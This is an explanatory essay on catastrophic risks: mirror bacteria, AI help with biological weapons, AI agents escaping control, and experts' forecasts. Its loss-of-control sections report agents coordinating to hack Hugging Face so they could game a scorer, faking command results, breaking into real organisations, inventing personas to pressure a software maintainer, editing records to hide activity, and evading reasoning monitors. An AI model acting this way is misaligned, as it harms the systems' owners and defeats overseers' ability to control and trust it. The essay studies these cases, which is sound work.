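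Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. The warning's worst case, which Common Dreams quotes, is "pervasive lethal infections" across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The argument about design and evolution is strongest here, because evolution could hardly reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

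Nobody has seen how such a bacterium would behave, though, and it might struggle to survive because much of the food in nature would have the wrong shape for it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that a lack of predators might make up for this. According to *KZ24's Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules could make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, even if they helped it evade immunity. The case for caution is that an error could be impossible to undo, and it doesn't depend on being sure that the worst would happen.

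Some of the scientists who signed had been working towards mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to create a mirror cell before she changed course. The signatories believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

Research bodies have taken up the warning quickly. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on it in June 2025, and the US National Academies held a workshop and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders have said they won't pay for such work. These responses are not entirely independent of the warning's signatories, because the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which they organise meetings, asked the National Academies to hold their workshop.

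RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy wouldn't work, because the materials and skills are available around the world. It recommends openness and early cooperation with China.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much earlier research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly, and the signatories want that work to continue. They see few benefits in a living mirror bacterium, so giving it up is easier to justify than giving up most research on dangerous germs, which scientists often defend as necessary for vaccines and treatments.

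## Whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build

The people who have wanted to cause mass death with germs have so far lacked the skill, so the danger would grow if AI could supply it. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, might guide someone with little training through work that normally takes years to learn. A biological design model might help trained scientists make something they otherwise couldn't. Design models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they generate new sequences, which someone then has to build and test.

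AI coaching would mainly increase the number of people able to make germs that already exist. Design tools would increase that number less, but might let experts make germs worse than any found in nature. In a RAND podcast (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra draws a similar distinction and adds a third danger, that AI could help people get around the controls on dangerous materials.

The two kinds of help also need different evidence. Researchers who want to show that coaching works have to give some novices a model and others only the internet, then watch both groups work in a laboratory. To show that design tools work, somebody has to build the designs and find that they do something experts couldn't have achieved without the model. Nobody can ethically run either test on a germ that might start a pandemic, so researchers use harmless substitutes.

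### Written tests

Much of the early alarm about AI coaching came from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, which virologists mostly learn by doing. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems. That result is now old, and the test did not measure whether a novice could use such answers.

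In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks, though only tasks done on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. (Those two figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 probably includes a statistical adjustment.) Novices with models also often did worse than the models alone, which suggests that they didn't know how to get the best answers or recognise them.

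### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the best test of coaching yet. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

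The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both the researchers and a group of outside forecasters had expected a very different result.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
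|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A difference of one person is almost no evidence of whether AI helps. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The main result is therefore compatible with AI being either useless or considerably helpful.

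The other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them.

The researchers also pooled the results from all the tasks. This analysis suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range easily includes no effect and is well short of a tenfold improvement. The same analysis puts the gain for the whole sequence at only about 1.3, although multiplying three gains of 1.4 would give nearly threefold. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less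 weight than one fixed in advance. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

The participants' chat logs help explain why the benefit was so small. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. As a result, people with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. By the end, people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, and people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

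### What the trial can't show about newer models

The trial does show that a model's high score on a written test is poor evidence that a novice can do the work with its help. Nearly all participants failed even though they had access to o3, which had outscored most virologists on such a test.

It says much less about the models available in late 2026. The trial ended in August 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end. Wrong sequences are the sort of mistake that better models may make less often, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already do. They also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Novices may get better at asking questions too, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a single picture of their work. (It isn't obvious that more practice would have helped, because the heaviest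 users did no better than the rest at growing cells.)

The conditions were also easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials discreetly, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they couldn't study at home or ask an experienced friend for help, as an attacker might.

More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, which should worry people who rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The researchers had expected this step to be hard for novices because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The difficult parts were assembling the DNA and producing the virus, and at least the first of these depends heavily on information that a better model could supply.

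Automation might also reduce the need for skilled hands. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers asked a language model to write instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine step in biology. The model made some coding errors but corrected them when shown the error messages. All three attempts on the robot then worked. Three successes at one routine step don't show that a virus could be made this way, but Hong and colleagues' trial didn't test automation. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, or running unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous germ.

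### How developers rate their own models

AI companies also test their models before release to decide what safeguards they need. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat. It first gave a model this rating in July 2025, as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. The results of Hong and colleagues' trial, which was already under way, suggest that OpenAI was right to call this a precaution.

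According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has restricted some of them more tightly. In September 2026 it judged that Opus 5.5, released that month, could help with known biological weapons but not with novel ones.

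These ratings are decisions about precautions and don't measure how many more people could now build a weapon. A company that can't rule out a danger has good reason to act as though it exists. Outsiders also can't repeat most of the tests, and a company might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress people or play them down to release it sooner.

Anthropic has some evidence that models help trained people more than the novice trial might suggest. In tests it reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored about 64 percent on planning tasks with a model and 37 percent with only the internet. None of the plans would have fully worked, though, and the biologists didn't have to carry them out.

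### Viruses written by AI

Researchers have built viruses designed by AI models. According to The New York Times, scientists have long been able to make viruses by copying known genomes, but writing a complete new genome is much harder because a single mutation can stop a virus from working. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in August, reported the first success in doing this with AI.

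This is the experiment Noah Smith and his critics argued over, in which 16 of 285 designs worked. The 16 viruses infect the bacterium *E. coli*. According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature spark medical hope*, some differed from their closest natural relative by hundreds of mutations, and one was different enough that it might count as a new species.

A mixture of the AI-designed viruses killed *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus on which the designs were based, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not, according to CAS, a scientific information service. This is the most important result for judging uplift. The models appear to have given skilled people something useful that natural viruses did not provide, although no second team of experts tried to do the same thing without AI.

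Making a virus that could start a pandemic would be much harder than making these viruses. The natural virus has one of the smallest genomes known, about 5,400 letters of DNA, while a coronavirus has about 30,000 letters of RNA. CAS says that as genomes get longer, the number of designs someone would have to build and test grows far faster than the computation needed to generate them.

A rough calculation, which isn't from CAS, shows how steep that growth could be. About 1 in 18 of the short designs worked. If every stretch of 5,400 letters had the same independent chance of being sound, only about 1 in 9 million designs the length of a coronavirus would work. If better models raised the success rate for short genomes to one half, the rate Kaelber gives for the much simpler task of designing certain proteins, about 1 in 48 of the long designs would work. The assumption of equal, independent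 chances is crude, but the calculation shows why a low success rate today gives only limited reassurance about later models.

A working genome is not necessarily dangerous, and nobody can be sure how well a new virus spreads between people without releasing it. Tom Ellis, who works on synthetic genomes at Imperial College London, told the Guardian that the results were impressive but also showed how hard more complex genomes will be to design. He accepts that a model trained on dangerous pathogens could help someone design more harmful viruses, but he thinks it is an exaggeration to talk of a threat from whole genomes designed by AI when easier routes exist.

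Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote a commentary accompanying the paper, were more worried. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they want the law to require synthesis screening, which is currently voluntary.

Changing part of a known virus is probably a more immediate danger than designing a whole new one. Kaelber describes a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the outer coat of a harmless virus that can't reproduce, so that it could carry treatments into the brain. The company said in a press release that the redesigned virus delivered DNA to 94 percent of the neurons in the brains of specially bred mice. If that is right, AI can already help experts change which organs a virus reaches. Kaelber thinks that states, companies and even some university laboratories could afford work on this scale.

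The two kinds of help may not stay separate. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents built on language models could take the first steps in operating biological design tools. Someone who doesn't know how to use such a tool might eventually ask a chatbot to run it. The results don't establish how well agents can design things, and Lee and colleagues call for tests of this. Someone would still have to build the design, the stage at which most of the novices in the trial failed.

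### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used its Claude models for biology that could support weapons development. The company said it was not claiming that they meant any harm, and it withheld the names of the countries and institutions. As far as Anthropic knew, no other firm had published evidence of this kind.

Three cases involved viruses. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that might make chikungunya, a painful disease carried by mosquitoes, spread better and evade immunity. They seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In another, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The third was a grant application about the family of viruses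 that includes smallpox. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The stated aim was to learn how to weaken such a virus, so the filters allowed it.

The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which don't spread from person to person and so couldn't cause a pandemic. One researcher was looking for new painkillers and other medicines, but the same methods could have produced paralysing agents. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

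Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, found the cases "chilling". In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he described them as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. According to Wain-Hobson, the virologist Kristian Andersen dismissed the work as "just basic research". Wain-Hobson has long criticised risky virology experiments and thinks Andersen is far too relaxed.

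Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, took a position between them. He said nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme, because that would require knowing much more about the scientists, their institutions and their funding. Wain-Hobson replies that conscientious researchers would hardly hide who they were, as these people did. This is a fair point about the scientist who wanted the toxins kept vague, but it is weaker as a general argument. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned, so even a researcher with innocent aims would have had to hide their location to use it.

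Even if all the scientists had been working on weapons, the cases would provide little evidence of how much AI helped them. Anthropic judged that its models gave mostly clerical help with the bird flu research, since the researcher had used only the weakest ones. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist time, but it isn't help with making a virus. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, said he saw nothing in the examples that people couldn't have done without AI. But he added that AI puts such work within reach of more people and might discover new ways to make germs more harmful. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks that current chatbots haven't transformed the threat, but that models specialising in biology might.

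The cases do show that trained scientists with laboratory access will break the rules to get this help. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses.

### Which kind of help has the better evidence

The evidence is stronger for design models that extend what experts can do than for models that coach people. King and colleagues used design models to make working viruses that did something a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not. The evidence for coaching comes from one trial with old models, in which the best estimate of the effect was small and the true effect might have been zero. Stronger evidence doesn't make design models the greater danger today, because the viruses were harmless to people and the scientists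 who made them were among the best in the field.

A new laboratory trial with current models would do the most to settle the matter, again with the safety filters off and a harmless virus. It would need to be much larger if it used novices. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in success from 6.6 percent, the researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as before. (The sample sizes here come from a standard formula and not from Hong and colleagues.)

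A trial with biology graduates would be cheaper and probably more informative. If 40 percent of them could complete the work without AI and 60 percent could with it, about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Biology graduates are also more like the people in Anthropic's five cases, and the scientists whom a state or a well-funded cult would recruit. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of this kind. A third group with access to design tools as well as a chatbot could show whether the two together help more than either does alone.

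## Whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe themselves

When AI helps someone make a dangerous germ, a person still has to want the germ. Loss of control requires no such person. The argument that it could end in catastrophe has five steps:

1. Training rewards what a system does, whatever the system's reasons for doing it.
2. A system can therefore learn an aim that differs from the one its developers had in mind.
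3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or changes it, so a system that plans well has a reason to avoid correction.
4. Developers compete, which rewards them for releasing systems before they know how to detect or fix such problems.
5. A capable enough system with the wrong aim could do harm that nobody can reverse.

Much of the early evidence came from simple programs, like the one that kept running to the right even after experimenters moved its coin. In the summer of 2026, much more serious evidence came from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, running software and using websites as a person would.

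### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test in which each agent had to break into software and retrieve a secret code. The company meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared internal service since May, during training. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, but tests resumed and the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

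METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, sent three people to OpenAI to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets.

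The agents' apparent motive was to cheat. Within four hours, they had found a way to work out the secret codes without doing the exercise. But they had read that the scorer might also check how an agent got its code. The reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. (These reasons come from text the agents wrote as they worked, which isn't always a reliable guide to what drives a model.) In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their codes, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

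The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated to touch a real company's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

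### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into the real systems of one of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

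The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

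The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, caught its own case sooner. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and within about an hour it had ended all the runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most came from one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

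Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, misbehaving in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

More cases were reported later that year. In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, as Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that AI models being tested had read confidential records at Indian organisations, none of which had detected the intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026).

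Some of the misbehaviour happened outside hacking tests. A small Claude model that Anthropic had set to practise tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

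### How far the incidents support the argument

There is now very good evidence that training rewards behaviour whatever the reasons behind it. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model in the July attack, and that the training then reinforced it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward.

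The agents also acted on an aim that nobody had given them, roughly to satisfy the scorer by any available means. According to a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, greater competence can make matters worse, because such a system then pursues the wrong aim more effectively.

The claim that models have such an aim across settings, rather than a habit that appears only in some, is still an inference. When OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ordinary products, but less so about research settings, where developers often leave those protections out.

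The evidence that AI systems avoid correction is mixed. Agents in the July attack collected passwords and access that would be useful for almost any purpose. Greenblatt and his colleagues studied roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had deliberately faked command results in more than 7 percent of them, although the fakes they saw were all easily spotted trials. In late 2025, researchers working with an Alibaba model noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

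But Greenblatt found that the July agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly hiding their cheating from an automatic scorer. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer reacted, which an agent trying to survive would be unlikely to do. However, the argument requires only that an agent's aim survives, even if the agent doesn't, and ending a run served that aim here. Still, none of the investigations described an agent resisting shutdown, which is the most important behaviour for the argument to establish.

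The role of competition is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their tests without the safeguards they put on public products, which could be a sign of haste. But AISI, which has no product to sell, made a similar mistake. It gave agents open internet access and admits that it didn't reconsider that access quickly enough as models improved.

OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because of safety concerns. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in some of OpenAI's tests, the successor was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This is one company over two months, but it fits the view that competition allows only short delays.

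The claim that AI systems could cause irreversible harm still rests entirely on inference. The July agents cooperated in their hundreds and kept going for days. A takeover would probably require both, but the agents didn't control anything that could kill large numbers of people. To kill on that scale, a system would have to get hold of weapons, a pathogen or the networks that supply food, water and power, and then keep people from taking them back.

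### Misaligned systems or careless tests

Many people see these incidents mainly as failures of ordinary security. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, rejects "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and calls the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth before safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also says it was one of 80 known incidents. Anthropic thinks its own three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of getting models to behave as their developers intend. It found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

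A Hugging Face engineer who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior". The term fits a system that does what someone asked, but in a way that person would never have approved.

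OpenAI concluded that the breach involving its models was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In his view, all three came together in a real system in July.

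Careless testing explains how the agents got out much better than it explains why they tried. An ordinary program in the same badly secured system wouldn't have attacked anyone. Bad set-up is a good excuse in Anthropic's cases, because the company had told the models that nothing they touched was real. It is a weaker excuse in AISI's, because although a mistake in the instructions made some tasks look impossible without going out of bounds, agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Anthropic later reviewed the case and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people.

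The July attack suggests that training agents to stop and report impossible tasks should partly help, if they turn to extreme methods mostly when they are stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI says it is doing this training. Anthropic reports that its newer models are less likely to behave as Mythos 5 did.

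The harm was limited. None of the accounts mentions a death, and none describes a system that people tried and failed to stop. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and in the summer, 54 days passed between an agent's first unapproved internet access and the security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack.

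Experts disagree about how serious this risk is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says significant losses of control are already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The UN panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect failures to make institutions more cautious. Several US banks are reportedly restricting what their AI agents can access, which is some sign of this.

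### People who use AI to attack infrastructure or seize power

India's cybersecurity agency has found criminals using freely available AI tools to break into organisations for money. Attacks that used to take days from first entry to final damage now take a few hours.

US senator Mark Warner said in June 2026 that a general had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. This account is second-hand, and IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the National Security Agency has made no official statement confirming it. OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of the models in the July attack.

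It is much less clear how many people such attacks could kill. No known cyberattack has killed large numbers of people. If several countries lost power and water for weeks, a great many people might die as hospitals failed and food ran short. But to kill 5 billion, the outages would have to be nearly worldwide and last for months despite engineers' efforts to repair the damage. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. An attack could more plausibly cause billions of deaths by helping to start a nuclear war than by only cutting off electricity.

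AI might also help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, the plotters would need far fewer allies. This is an argument about future systems, and no known coup has worked this way.

The July attack gives some reason for hope, because some agents refused, and some reason for worry, because others took orders from whichever agent gave them. A person who controlled a model's training could also try to remove its tendency to refuse. A seizure of power might not kill many people. It matters to the present-generation case mainly because war or mass repression might follow, though people alive today would also have strong reasons to avoid living under a permanent dictatorship.

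### Why this risk is harder to measure than the biological one

Laboratory leaks and biological attacks have a long record, though it includes no confirmed engineered pandemic. The record for AI agents is very short, and two rates from it differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Anthropic found break-ins in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12. The tests were different, and AISI's runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Neither rate can be used to estimate how often to expect a catastrophe.

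Counts of reported incidents don't settle whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Some of that rise could reflect more people looking for them.

AI also changes much faster than germs do. The UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold a year, so findings about any one model go out of date quickly.

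A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, a difficulty biologists don't face. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't try a model in every situation and has to rely on more limited checks. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. Models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was in a test, so test results may become harder to interpret.

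Developers also hold most of the evidence. The three investigators from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's own computers. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst.

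Access improved somewhat in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside groups, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they provide less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had committed to. Apollo Research, one of the groups, has published its terms, which let OpenAI remove confidential information from Apollo's reports but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

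Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of AI incidents. Transluce, another of the four groups, traced an attempted attack on a US Education Department website to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. But Google disclosed its model's three break-ins four months after they happened, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. If a laboratory causes a deadly outbreak, patients will arrive at hospitals even if the laboratory admits nothing, but an AI company may be the only one that knows an incident took place.

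## How likely forecasters think a catastrophe is

Forecasters have no past cases to count, so they have to rely on judgement. Some work alone and split the question into steps. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord got his 10 percent estimate of the risk from AI by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20 percent chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe.

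The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used more steps. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), lists his probabilities for 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. Developers can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a bearable cost: 65 percent.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 percent.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look good enough to use: 40 percent.
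4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives about 14 percent. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives about 6 percent, so mild disagreement at every step more than halves the estimate. Carlsmith first put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and later at more than 10 percent.

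Other estimates combine the views of many people. The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results AI Impacts published in September. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's latest answers on catastrophe. All the group figures below are medians, except those from Metaculus.

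| Source and date | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe | 2120 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.1%, AI specialists 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI specialists 3% |
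| Tournament follow-up survey | Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.8% |
| Tournament follow-up survey | Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.01% |
| Metaculus, 2022 | AI failure kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 4% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Engineered pathogen cuts the population by at least 10% within five years | 2100 | 7.6% |
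| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| FRI panel, May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Shulman and Thornley multiplied two Metaculus forecasts to get a 7.6 percent chance that an engineered pathogen causes the population to fall by a tenth. The forecasts gave a 33 percent chance of such a fall for any reason, and a 23 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause if it happened. The result is more than nine times the superforecasters' figure for nearly the same event.

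### Months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in the risks being forecast. They made forecasts, then revised them over four stages while working in teams that wrote down the best arguments on each side. FRI gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

FRI could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. People with high scores tended to think the risks were lower. Among AI specialists, the top fifth put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than specialists because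 they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts. A high score may therefore reflect good judgement or just familiarity with how other superforecasters think.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that months of argument did not produce the hoped-for agreement between AI specialists and superforecasters. The specialists still considered extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

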